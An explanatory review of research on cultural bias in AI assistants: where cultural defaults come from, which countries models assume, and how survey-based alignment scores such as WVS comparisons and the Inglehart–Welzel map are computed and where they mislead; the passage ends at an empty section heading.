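# Cultural assumptions in AI assistants: how they are built in, whom they fail, and how inclusiveness can be measured

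## What culture means for an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a language model that a company offers to the public or builds into a product, such as a chatbot or an email drafting tool. People in nearly every country use these systems to get advice, draft letters and learn about customs. Many such requests have no answer that would suit everyone, because any answer about manners, family, food or work depends on assumptions about what is normal. Research on culture in AI studies where a model gets these assumptions, whom they fit, and whether the model can change them for a different user.

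In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) use the test case of a user who asks for the best way to disagree with a boss in a meeting. They would have the assistant recommend an open, factual debate to a Dutch user. To a Japanese user, it should suggest an indirect approach or waiting for a private moment, to save face. They attribute the difference to power distance, a term from cross-cultural psychology for how far people in a society accept an unequal distribution of power. Either piece of advice could do real damage in the other office. Since the question doesn't say where the office is, they recommend that the assistant ask first.

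### Where culture enters

In pretraining, the first stage of making a model, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. To predict how a letter of condolence continues, or what a host in a story does when a guest refuses food, it has to pick up regularities in how people behave, even though nobody writes cultural rules into it at this stage. It has more to learn from places where people have written more, so the mix of languages in the collection is a likely source of cultural bias. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers with those of survey participants in Egypt and the United States, and studied two factors, the mix of languages in pretraining and the language of the prompt.

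Post-training covers the later stages, in which examples and ratings shape how the model answers. Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers often train a second model, a reward model, to stand in for the raters. In its classic form it reads a request and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same request, with a note of which one a person preferred. Training adjusts the numbers so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible under the formula

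$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Further training then pushes the assistant toward answers with a high *r*. Whether the raters found bluntness refreshing or rude affects *r*, and through it how blunt the assistant is with everyone.

Some evidence suggests that this route matters. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reward models pick the culturally fitting answer out of four, for ten cultures. The best model averaged 76.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The models did well on safety questions for every culture and worst on questions about values. The researchers then trained the same small assistant separately with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that scored higher on the first test produced assistants that did better on separate cultural tests,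 and the score explained over 60 percent of the variation. Scores on a translated test of general ability predicted almost none of it. A good score does not prove understanding, because most of the reward models relied on surface features, such as an explicit cultural label in the answer.

After training, culture can still enter through the text a model receives along with the question. The company running a product can put instructions before the conversation that the user never sees. It can also add a user profile, a short list of facts such as age, education and region. The conversation itself provides more hints as it goes on. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these routes for health advice. It simulated 60 users from six cultures, each with a history of 18 conversations, and put 52 health questions from real forums to five models on behalf of each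 user. With the question alone, GPT-5.2 accommodated the user's cultural norms 3.5 percent of the time. Adding the conversation history raised this to 6.5 percent, and stating the user's norms in the hidden instructions raised it to 22.2 percent. The figures are rough, because another model scored the answers and agreed with human annotators on fewer than two thirds of those they checked, but more explicit information helped more.

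### The Google Research framework

So far, "culture" has covered table manners, moral convictions and the right tone for an email. Anthropologists and sociologists have long argued about the word. In their framework, published in March 2026, Dev and colleagues at Google Research deliberately avoid this argument. They want something a developer can test, so they divide culture into domains and list topics under each.

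Cultural production is what people make, such as dishes, clothes, buildings and music. Behavior and practices are what people do, for example at weddings, funerals and festivals. Knowledge and values are what people know, believe and think right, including moral codes, founding myths, idioms and the stereotypes a group holds. Social scientists usually divide culture only into material and non-material. Dev and colleagues want this finer division because testing what a model has stored about a belief differs from testing how the model behaves.

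They then define "cultural intelligence" as a sequence of capabilities that a system needs. Sensing means noticing that culture bears on a request. The answer to "What is a typical breakfast dish?" depends on the user's background even though the question mentions no place, whereas the boiling point of water does not. Some cases are harder to classify. A haiku has the same structure everywhere, but Japanese poets count morae (units of sound shorter than many syllables) and English ones traditionally count syllables.

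Scoping means working out which culture is relevant. A user may name Tokyo, or may mention *poriyal*, which suggests a Tamil setting. Cues can conflict, as when someone with an American internet address writes "flat" for an apartment. If a user asks whether chips come hot or cold and there are no other cues, the assistant should cover both the cold American kind and the hot British kind.

The remaining part is fluency, the quality of the answer itself, and it presents most of the difficulty. The facts have to be right. An account of a Christian wedding in Kerala, in southern India, should include the Minnukettu ceremony rather than describe a generic Kerala wedding or a Western church service. The answer should also show the variety within a culture. For example, a typical Indian breakfast means *parathas* in the north and *idli* or *dosa* in the south. Finally, the tone has to suit the situation.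 A formal Japanese business email calls for honorific language, so a literal translation of "no worries" would be inappropriate.

The division is useful mainly for diagnosis. An assistant that gives a Japanese employee bad advice about the boss may have missed that the question was cultural, guessed the wrong country, or identified the right country but used the wrong tone, and a developer would fix each of these differently. But the framework is a plan for measurement and includes no scores for any model. Some of its recommended answers are also rather simplistic. "If Dutch, debate openly" applies one rule to an entire country, though some Dutch managers surely hate being contradicted in front of their team. Dev and colleagues concede part of this. They built their list mostly from thought experiments about geographic cultures, and they warn that a test that rewards conformity to dominant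 norms could reinforce an oppressive status quo. They leave open which culture a model should follow, and when.

### Knowledge, values and style

Competence in one part of culture is weak evidence of competence in another. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and identifies nine separate capabilities that researchers work on. Of the papers that try to improve a system, 82 percent target only one of these, and progress on one does not automatically carry over to the rest. For an assistant that gives advice, the most important distinction is between cultural knowledge, cultural values and communication style.

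Cultural knowledge is the ability to state correctly what people somewhere do or think. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested it using ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. These people had rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were, such as flirting, talking or reading a newspaper in various situations, and four recent models had to estimate each society's average rating. The models did poorly, although earlier work had found models better than most human participants at judging such norms within the United States. For each scenario, the spread of a model's 90 estimates was typically only 0.43 to 0.49 times the spread of the real averages, so the models made societies look less than half as different as they are. They were also often wrong about which societies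 were stricter, with correlations between estimated and real ratings averaging only 0.23 to 0.33. The experiment cannot settle whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to draw it out.

Values are a separate matter because they show in what a system recommends. A model could report accurately that most people in a country disapprove of divorce and still ignore that disapproval when advising unhappy spouses there. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier research in which models recognized that countries differ in their value orientations but often failed to adjust their advice. In the terms of *The Culture Within* (2026), a model may encode a norm without relying on it. In the health experiment, the instructions stated the user's norms plainly, yet in more than three quarters of cases GPT-5.2 failed to accommodate the ones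 the user followed. Ignorance of the culture therefore explains little of the failure. Cultural knowledge cannot settle whether an assistant *ought* to share a user's values.

Communication style is how an assistant expresses a given message. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) isolates it with 48 short conversations between, for instance, a boss and an employee or two neighbors. Each conversation has five possible replies that give the same message in different tones, such as from proud to humble. Annotators from eight countries chose the most fitting reply, and five models then chose one for each country. On average, the models' choices fell within the accepted range 64 percent of the time for the United States and 49 percent for India.

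These percentages should be read with caution because each country had only three annotators. The accepted range is the middle half of a bell curve fitted to their choices, rounded outward or inward to whole replies. In the researchers' example, the range covers three of the five replies, so a random pick would fall within it 60 percent of the time. If a country's three annotators happen to disagree, the range widens and the test becomes easier. The design is more convincing than the numbers because it shows how to test style while holding the facts constant. The annotators' choices varied with the relationship as well as the country. Indian annotators, for example, favored more gratitude at work than within the family.

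### Countries and languages as stand-ins

Nearly all of these experiments sort people by country. Culture has no natural unit, so measuring it requires a cultural proxy, a measurable stand-in such as country, language or religion. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that 37 used geographical region, 35 used language and 17 used both. They call this practice sociologically problematic, because the West has as many different cultural groups as anywhere else, but still practically useful, because it is enough to show that models serve some populations worse than others. Convenience is also a big reason for using these proxies, since every prompt is already in some language and the big opinion surveys publish their results by country.

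The best known of those is the World Values Survey (WVS), which supplies the data for many measures of how closely a model's answers match a nation's. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981, and researchers have repeated it roughly every five years, in about 120 societies in total. Its questions cover topics including religion, family, work, politics, trust and tolerance of minorities. For the seventh wave, which ran mainly from 2017 to 2022, the WVS set a target of 1,200 effective interviews per country, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and at least 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China. Most interviews were face to face, with adults in private households. National teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speaks. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026,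 according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page.

The survey's design limits what the data can show. Fifteen hundred interviews give a reasonable national average for China but very little information about a single province or a small faith. People whose language falls below the 15 percent threshold presumably answer in another language or drop out. The questions are about convictions, so the survey doesn't cover everyday manners, such as how to refuse a second helping of food.

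People who share a language can still differ in culture. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt's language as a proxy for culture but acknowledges that the proxy is noisy. In a study by Eriksson and colleagues, for example, Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire and their norms differed, but none of the four models reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

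Proxies can also contradict each other. If a Nigerian nurse has lived in Rotterdam for a year and writes to her assistant in English, her nationality, address and language suggest different cultures. The WVS would count her as part of the Dutch population, since it samples residents regardless of citizenship. People within a country also differ by class and education, which is why AlKhamissi and colleagues described their simulated survey participants by social class, education and age as well as nationality.

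Some people disagree with their own culture's norms. Varadarajan and colleagues built this into their simulated users by linking each norm to one or more values and deciding at random whether each user held each value. For example, the Afghan norm that a patient may hesitate to ask questions rests on respect for authority and on politeness. A user with both values follows the norm, a user with neither avoids it, and a user with only one is neutral. Real Afghans do not acquire their values at random, but a system that treats all ten simulated Afghans alike is responding to their nationality and ignoring their individual values.

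### The missing theory of culture

Researchers in the field know most of this. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) collected the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers. Forty percent of the papers listed covering too few cultures, 28 percent listed categories too coarse for the variation within a group, and 12 percent listed using a fixed test when culture changes. Zhou and colleagues think the same limitations recur because the field has no theory of what culture is, so researchers choose a proxy for each paper and then acknowledge its shortcomings.

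They borrow a theory from sociocultural linguistics, in which people *produce* identity as they deal with one another. One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina students at an American high school. One addresses the other in Spanish, and the other snaps back that her Spanish is nothing special. By quarreling over it, both confirm that Spanish marks a person as Mexican at that school. A database entry saying that Mexican Americans speak Spanish would leave out most of what happened in this exchange.

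Zhou and colleagues conclude from this theory that systems which mine the internet for comments about a culture can only learn stereotypes, usually those of whoever wrote the text, and that they miss whatever nobody thinks worth remarking on. Such comments contain folklore about a culture, which can differ from how its people actually behave. Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink is a sign that a speaker may come from the American Midwest, but the widespread idea that Midwesterners say "pop" is folklore about them, and it can outlive the habit. Similarly, Pittsburghers still have a reputation for unpretentious toughness that dates from the steel mills, though many of them now work in hospitals and universities.

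This fits an odd finding by Eriksson and colleagues. The models placed societies fairly well on kissing and flirting, but badly on talking and reading a newspaper. They were more accurate on behaviors that people more often objected to as vulgar, even after allowing for how much societies differed on them. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about differences of that kind, but the finding is only a correlation. The argument is also weaker for pretraining as a whole than for databases of cultural facts, because a model's training text includes many letters and recipes that people wrote in their own way, without trying to explain themselves to outsiders.

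Zhou and colleagues propose that much of this work would be better described as localization, the long-established practice of adapting a product to a particular market. A team that localizes has to say what the product is for and who will use it, which narrows the problem. For a health chatbot, the users' medical literacy may matter more than their nationality. A recipe app can safely suggest local substitutes for an ingredient, but a medical app may do better to assume less about the patient. Localizing also makes unflattering choices explicit, such as picking one variety of Spanish over the others for a website that offers "Spanish", so that developers at least make them knowingly.

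The proposal suits products with a defined job much better than a general assistant, whose maker can't list its uses or users in advance. A company that builds a tool for its own Rotterdam office can find out how people there disagree with their managers, and can correct the tool when it gets this wrong. People anywhere in the world can ask a public chatbot how to disagree with a manager, often without giving any clue to where they work.

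## The culture a model assumes when it knows nothing about the user

A model's cultural default is the culture it assumes when a user gives no clue about where they live. For example, if someone asks what to serve overnight guests for breakfast, the assistant might suggest eggs, toast and coffee without mentioning where people eat that.

An assistant that assumes breakfast means eggs and toast may still describe a Tamil breakfast correctly when asked for one. *The Culture Within* shows how much a model's defaults can differ from what it knows. The study tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen (models from Meta, Google and Alibaba) on everyday situations, each with a record of how people in a particular country behave. The models picked the recorded behavior from two options far more often than they produced it in a free answer. Naming the country improved the free answers by 14.5 to 22.8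 percentage points, but the choices between options by only 5.7 to 11.4. Most of the benefit went to non-English-speaking countries, because the answers already suited English-speaking countries when the prompt named no country. Even when the prompt stated the local norm, models followed it in only 61 to 67 percent of cases for countries outside the English-speaking world if the country wasn't named, compared with 88 to 92 percent if it was.

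A model can also have a cultural default without being hostile to any group. It can write warmly about Nigerian weddings and still assume a white dress and a rehearsal dinner when a user just says "the wedding". *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025) looks for a subtle version of this by having models write interview scripts set in ten cultures and checking whether the text takes an insider's or an outsider's viewpoint. An interviewer who asks an American about her job and a Papuan about her fascinating traditions is polite to both, but assumes that the audience is more familiar with American life.

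### Questions with no neutral answer

Developers can nearly eliminate the default for some questions. An assistant can give temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, which adds only a few characters. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests models largely with questions about temperature, distance, speed, size and price, where an answer has to use some unit. Each conversation comes in six versions, from one with no hint about the user to one in which the user says "I am from" a named country. If a model favors one country's units in the version without hints, that is its default. The test also covers expressions of time and quantity, such as how late "late" is. For these, the researchers set no correct answer and recorded only how a model's answers changed with the hints.

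A father who asks when his son should move out is harder to serve. "Usually between 18 and 22" assumes a society where young adults set up on their own, but in many families a son stays until he marries, or stays for good and looks after his parents. "Whenever he feels ready" makes a less obvious assumption, that the son should decide, when his family may think the decision belongs to the household. The assistant could list several customs, but it would have to choose which ones, and the father wanted advice. It could ask where he lives, which is sensible here but would be tedious with every question.

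Choosing the default by population would not help much either. The assistant would assume that every unknown user is Indian or that every one is Chinese, and either choice would be wrong for more than four people in five. So no default is neutral for questions like these, though some are less harmful than others. An assistant can at least say what it is assuming ("in the United States, many people..."), so that the user can correct the assumption instead of absorbing it into her thinking and writing.

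### Which country models pick

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested which cultures models default to by asking questions that name no country. With help from GPT-5.1, they wrote 1,320 short questions, such as "What is the role of neighbors?" and "What traditional dances exist?", with 20 on each of 66 subjects. Each prompt had a placeholder for the country and told the model to choose the place itself and answer briefly. The researchers translated the questions into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680, and put them all to eight models: DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Next, Magistral Small, Command R, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini also labeled each answer with up to five places it referred to. In a manual check of 264 answers, these labels were right 98 percent of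 the time.

About two thirds of the answers concerned a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43 percent for Command R to 78 percent for GPT-4o mini, and it varied more by language, from 31 percent in English to 78 percent in Basque and 83 percent in Assamese. Choosing such a country is partly a reasonable guess about the user, since a question in Assamese very probably comes from northeastern India. It is much harder to infer where someone lives from a question in English, so the English results come closest to showing a model's default when it has no information about the user. Across 10,560 answers in English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

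In the other languages, too, the models often mentioned a few foreign countries. Excluding questions in a country's own official languages, the models mentioned Japan 13,261 times and the United States 9,518 times, with India, China and France well behind. Five of the models mentioned Japan most, GPT-4o mini and Command R mentioned the United States most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the two equally often. The United States led on geography and the economy, while Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. South Korea, which the models otherwise rarely mentioned, came third on media and entertainment.

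"Obsessed" is a strong word. In languages other than Japanese, the models mentioned Japan between five and six times per hundred answers, and English accounted for more than a fifth of those mentions. The prompt is also unusual because it makes the model choose a place as an example. Japan may make a good example, since its customs are distinctive and many people have written about them. The result doesn't imply that a user who asks for a breakfast idea will get a Japanese breakfast.

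That would explain why other tests find a different default. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), which mainly analyzes Google's Gemma-2-9B, reports that models "default overwhelmingly to Anglophone cultures". *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) put survey questions to GPT-5 and to DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, without naming any culture. Both models' answers were closest to those of the United States among the six countries compared, and DeepSeek's were furthest from China's. A model can apparently draw its examples from Japan even when its opinions are closest to those of the United States.

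### Advice on personal dilemmas

An assistant's opinions matter most when people ask it what to do. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her job. In another, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while the parents are struggling at home. The audit covered ten countries. For nine of them, each assistant received each dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The United States had only a plain English version, which brought the total to 840 answers.

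Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit averaged their ratings. It then took a question from the seventh wave of the WVS that seemed relevant to the dilemma, and converted the country's average answer *x* to the same five-point range:

$$\hat{x} = 1 + 4 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

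Here the minimum and maximum are meant to be the ends of the survey question's own scale. The gap is the judges' average rating of the advice minus the survey figure. If the average rating is 3.9 and the survey figure is 2.4, the gap is +1.5, so the advice is more individualist than the country.

The mean gap was +0.76. It was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) and smaller for Gemini (+0.46). Advice on women's careers and on marriage leaned furthest toward the individual, while advice on contradicting a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey figures. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and was +0.82 for India. Only Japan had a negative gap (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the assistants rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-minded, although the survey shows they are fairly individualist.

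These gaps are much less reliable than they look. The judges saw the answer and the user's country but not the dilemma, so their expectations about the country could have influenced their ratings, which agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). Survey averages are a questionable standard for a model in any case, and this audit seems to have used the wrong ones. It labels questions 31, 45, 71 and 75 of the World Values Survey as obedience, divorce, authority and gender roles. But question 31 asks whether men make better business executives, question 45 asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and questions 71 and 75 ask about confidence in the government and in universities. Only the fifth question, on the importance of religion, fits its label, and it covers two of the ten dilemmas.

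This mistake could be only in the write-up, but it seems to have affected the data too. In the audit's "divorce" column, Germans appear slightly less accepting than Indians, which would be very strange for divorce but is quite possible for respect for authority. The audit therefore probably compared advice about leaving an unhappy marriage with opinions about something else.

Another problem with the result for Japan is that its survey figure is exactly 5.00, the maximum, on four of the ten dilemmas, so the gap on those four could only be zero or negative. Nigeria has the reverse problem, with figures of 1.00 or 1.09 on four dilemmas. Jeripity Venkata found that the Japanese result holds without the three dilemmas on marriage and gender, but that check still included two of the dilemmas with a figure of 5.00. The advice to Japanese users averaged about 3.7, which is on the individualist side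 of the midpoint and almost identical to the average for Mexico, where the gap was slightly positive. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that the assistants stereotype the Japanese, though they may well do so.

The ratings of the advice are more useful without the survey figures. Most of the 840 prompts named the user's country, so they test how a model adapts as much as what it assumes. English prompts that named no country averaged 4.23 when the audit counted them as American and 4.17 when it counted them as Nigerian, so the models' default in English is clearly individualist. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average to about 3.8. With no country named, prompts in German, Russian, Portuguese and Spanish still averaged above 4, while those in Hindi averaged 3.15. Part of the high score comes from the dilemmas themselves, because users often say what they want ("I do not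 want to give up my career"), and an assistant that takes the user's side will look individualist in any country.

A March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial assistant in these studies of defaults. There seem to be no comparable results yet for assistants released in late 2026.

### Where the default comes from

The traditional explanation for a model's default culture is the uneven supply of training text. English makes up about 45 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining, while Hindi, with some 600 million speakers, makes up 0.2 percent. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that the larger a language's share of the archive, the more countries the models they tested mentioned when answering in that language (a rank correlation of 0.84). *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) examines early GPT-3,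 which predates modern assistants and had not yet gone through extensive fine-tuning, and finds that it could overwrite or even invert the values in a text, shifting them toward American ones.

Text about cultures other than the default still leaves traces in a model. In the Gemma-2-9B experiments of *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could often identify which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from, scoring 53 percent on a measure where guessing would score under 5 percent. An uneven supply of text may therefore affect which culture a model treats as most probable more than it affects which cultures the model knows.

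Researchers can test this explanation further by comparing a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with the finished version. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did so in English with eight pairs from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. These are the average counts per model over the 1,320 questions:

| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without a usable answer | 243 | 13 |
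| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |

Mentions of Japan rose after post-training in all eight pairs. The researchers conclude that post-training concentrates answers on both Japan and the United States, but their figures support this only for Japan. Base models often gave no usable answer, which lowered their raw counts for every country. Per hundred usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26. In four of the eight pairs, the raw number of US mentions also fell. Post-trained models named more countries (149 on average, up from 116) but spread their mentions less evenly among them.

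The comparison is also weaker because the base and finished models got different prompts. This is hard to avoid, since a base model continues text rather than following instructions, so its prompt included sample answers, which began by choosing a country. The researchers gave that prompt to three finished models too, and the leaning toward Japan, the United States and India largely remained.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern in international politics. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked models which side had acted more justifiably and which less. Their main analysis used the 31 of 79 scenarios where models usually reversed their answer when the question was reversed. They measured preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Zero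 is neutral, and positive scores here favor China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model, which is indistinguishable from neutral, and +2.91 after post-training, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

The other models in the study were Mistral 7B, Llama 3, Gemma 4, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4. Counting Qwen, six of the seven moved toward their maker's side after post-training. The three Western models became less favorable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favorable. With only seven models, this pattern could be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-Chinese. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Taking sides in a border dispute is also very different from making assumptions about everyday life, such as what people eat for breakfast.

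Evidence on whether a model's everyday values reflect its maker's culture is mixed. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models prioritize autonomy, while Chinese models prioritize harmony. That is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek model whose survey answers were closest to America's, unless Chinese models differ considerably from one another.

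The tendency to mention Japan seems to come more from the example answers a model is trained on than from the people who rate its answers. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OLMo, a family of open models, is available in versions from before and after this step. In OLMo-3-7B, mentions of Japan jumped from 35 to 395 with the example answers and then rose only to 478 in the later steps. The base version had failed to answer almost half the questions, but that accounts for only a small part of the jump. The raters may still have some influence, since the earlier experiment with 17 reward models indicated that ratings can carry culture. Readers can easily take the "humans" in Bladon and Bent's title to be these raters. Jeripity Venkata also suspects them, arguing that most come from English-speaking, individualist societies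 and may find advice to follow one's own wishes more helpful. A proper test of the raters would train one model on ratings from Lagos and a copy of it on ratings from Los Angeles, and none of these studies did that.

Company guidelines may also shape the culture a model assumes. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution, a set of principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 WVS questions, chosen mainly because countries disagree about them. Its answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, and Pakistan and Libya were at the bottom with correlations below 0.3. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. Removing the instruction that presented the task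 as a survey made Sonnet refuse more often but did not change the values it expressed, so these come from training rather than the instruction. On most questions Claude's position was more extreme than any country's average, though an individual person's answers can be too.

None of this evidence isolates the constitution's effect, because Pourdavood compared Claude with national populations, not with a similar model trained without a constitution. The audit of dilemmas offers a rough comparison. Jeripity Venkata partly attributes Claude's individualism to the constitution's emphasis on autonomy, but GPT-5.4, which Anthropic's constitution did not shape, scored slightly higher on individualism. OpenAI has its own written guidelines, so guidelines in general may still matter, but the wording of Anthropic's constitution is unlikely to be the main cause of Claude's individualism.

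The evidence that translated training data carries cultural assumptions into other languages is mostly indirect. A developer with few Hindi examples can translate English ones, and the model then learns to recommend an American breakfast in Hindi. This would explain why advice in German, Russian, Portuguese and Spanish was nearly as individualist as advice in English. It fits the results of the blank-place questions less well, because the languages with the least text, where developers have most reason to translate, produced the most answers about their own countries. Both patterns could also arise without translated data, if a model applies what it learned from English text when it answers in other languages. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same model with and without the translated examples and compare the two versions' answers in Hindi.

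## Comparing a model's values with opinion surveys

Several findings about default cultures come from giving a model a questionnaire written for people and looking for the country whose answers are most similar. This procedure placed Claude closest to Germany and DeepSeek V3.1 closest to the United States. The usual result is a cultural alignment score, which measures how closely a model's answers match those of a group of people. The procedure is cheap to run and the survey data are good, but the score also depends on technical choices unrelated to culture.

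### How researchers make a score

Researchers first choose survey items, usually dropping questions about income, health or personal experience because these make little sense for a model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, kept 143 items from the World Values Survey and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 items to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

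The next step is to get answers from the model. A country's answers to a survey question form a distribution, the share of its people who pick each option. Researchers can take a model's single most probable answer, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or have the model write a percentage for every option. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and six other models write percentages for 144 World Values Survey items, then compared those percentages with the answers from 66 countries.

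There are several ways to make the comparison, and they can disagree. Suppose an item has four options, numbered 1 to 4, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of a country's people choose them. The mean answer is 3.0. A model that says 3 every time matches this mean exactly, but nobody would call it a good picture of a country where 70 percent of people say something else. Total variation distance picks up the difference. For a country's shares *p* and a model's shares *q*, it is

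$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. For the model that always says 3, it is half of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.4, or 0.7. For a model that always says 4, it is 0.6. By this measure the second model is closer to the survey, even though its answer is a full point further from the mean.

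Total variation also ignores the order of the options, so it treats "agree" as no closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" is. Liu and colleagues avoid this with the Wasserstein distance *W*, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. For an item with *N* options, their score is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

and they average it over all items. The model that always says 3 gets 0.73 on the example. A model that knows nothing about the country and gives every option 25 percent gets 0.83. GPT-5 had the highest average in their study, 0.86, which sounds like 86 percent agreement but is much less impressive than that. DeepSeek-R1's scores ran from 0.79 for Egypt to 0.90 for the United States, so most of the information is in small differences near the top of the scale.

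How a researcher gets answers from the model can affect the result even more than the formula does. Libovický measured the squared difference between average answers after rescaling every item to run from 0 to 1. Americans and Britons differ by 0.009 on this measure, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. Mistral 7B's answers differed from Americans' by only 0.022 when it reasoned before answering and the program sampled its words at random. When the program always took the most probable next word, the difference was 0.188.

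Even the good match was partly misleading, because Mistral had roughly the right average on each question but its answers weren't related to one another as people's are. People who want a larger role for religion, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these links between answers and found that Mistral's differed from the American ones by 1.62, while no two of the human populations he compared differed by more than 0.95. He tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

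### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Many studies reduce a model's answers to a point on a map of the world's cultures drawn up by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map uses ten survey measures: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, attitudes to homosexuality and abortion, national pride, and two indexes of political priorities and personal autonomy. Its two axes come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture most of the variation among people.

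The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects how much religion matters. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize well-being, tolerance and individual autonomy. Inglehart and Welzel found that the two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries but only 39 percent of the variation between individuals, so the map describes countries much better than individuals. The map's description of values is also not entirely neutral. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), populations move toward the upper right as they become richer and better educated, in an "emancipatory moral progression", though someone who puts duty to family above personal choice might not consider this change progress.

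In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on this map. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, covers five models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and 107 countries and territories. The researchers told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey and asked the ten questions in English. For all models but GPT-3, they repeated this with nine variations of the wording, such as "typical person" and "world citizen". They then converted the answers into map coordinates with the same weights they had used for people. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) also uses the same calculations for model and survey answers, so that any gap comes from the answers rather than the scoring.

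GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were on the self-expression side. They varied more on the vertical axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were fairly secular and GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional.

As a simple remedy, Tao and colleagues also told the model that it was born and lived in a particular country. This reduced the average distance between GPT-4o and the countries from 2.42 to 1.57. For the three newest models, it brought the answers closer for 71 to 81 percent of countries. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland, which had been the closest match, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

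### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

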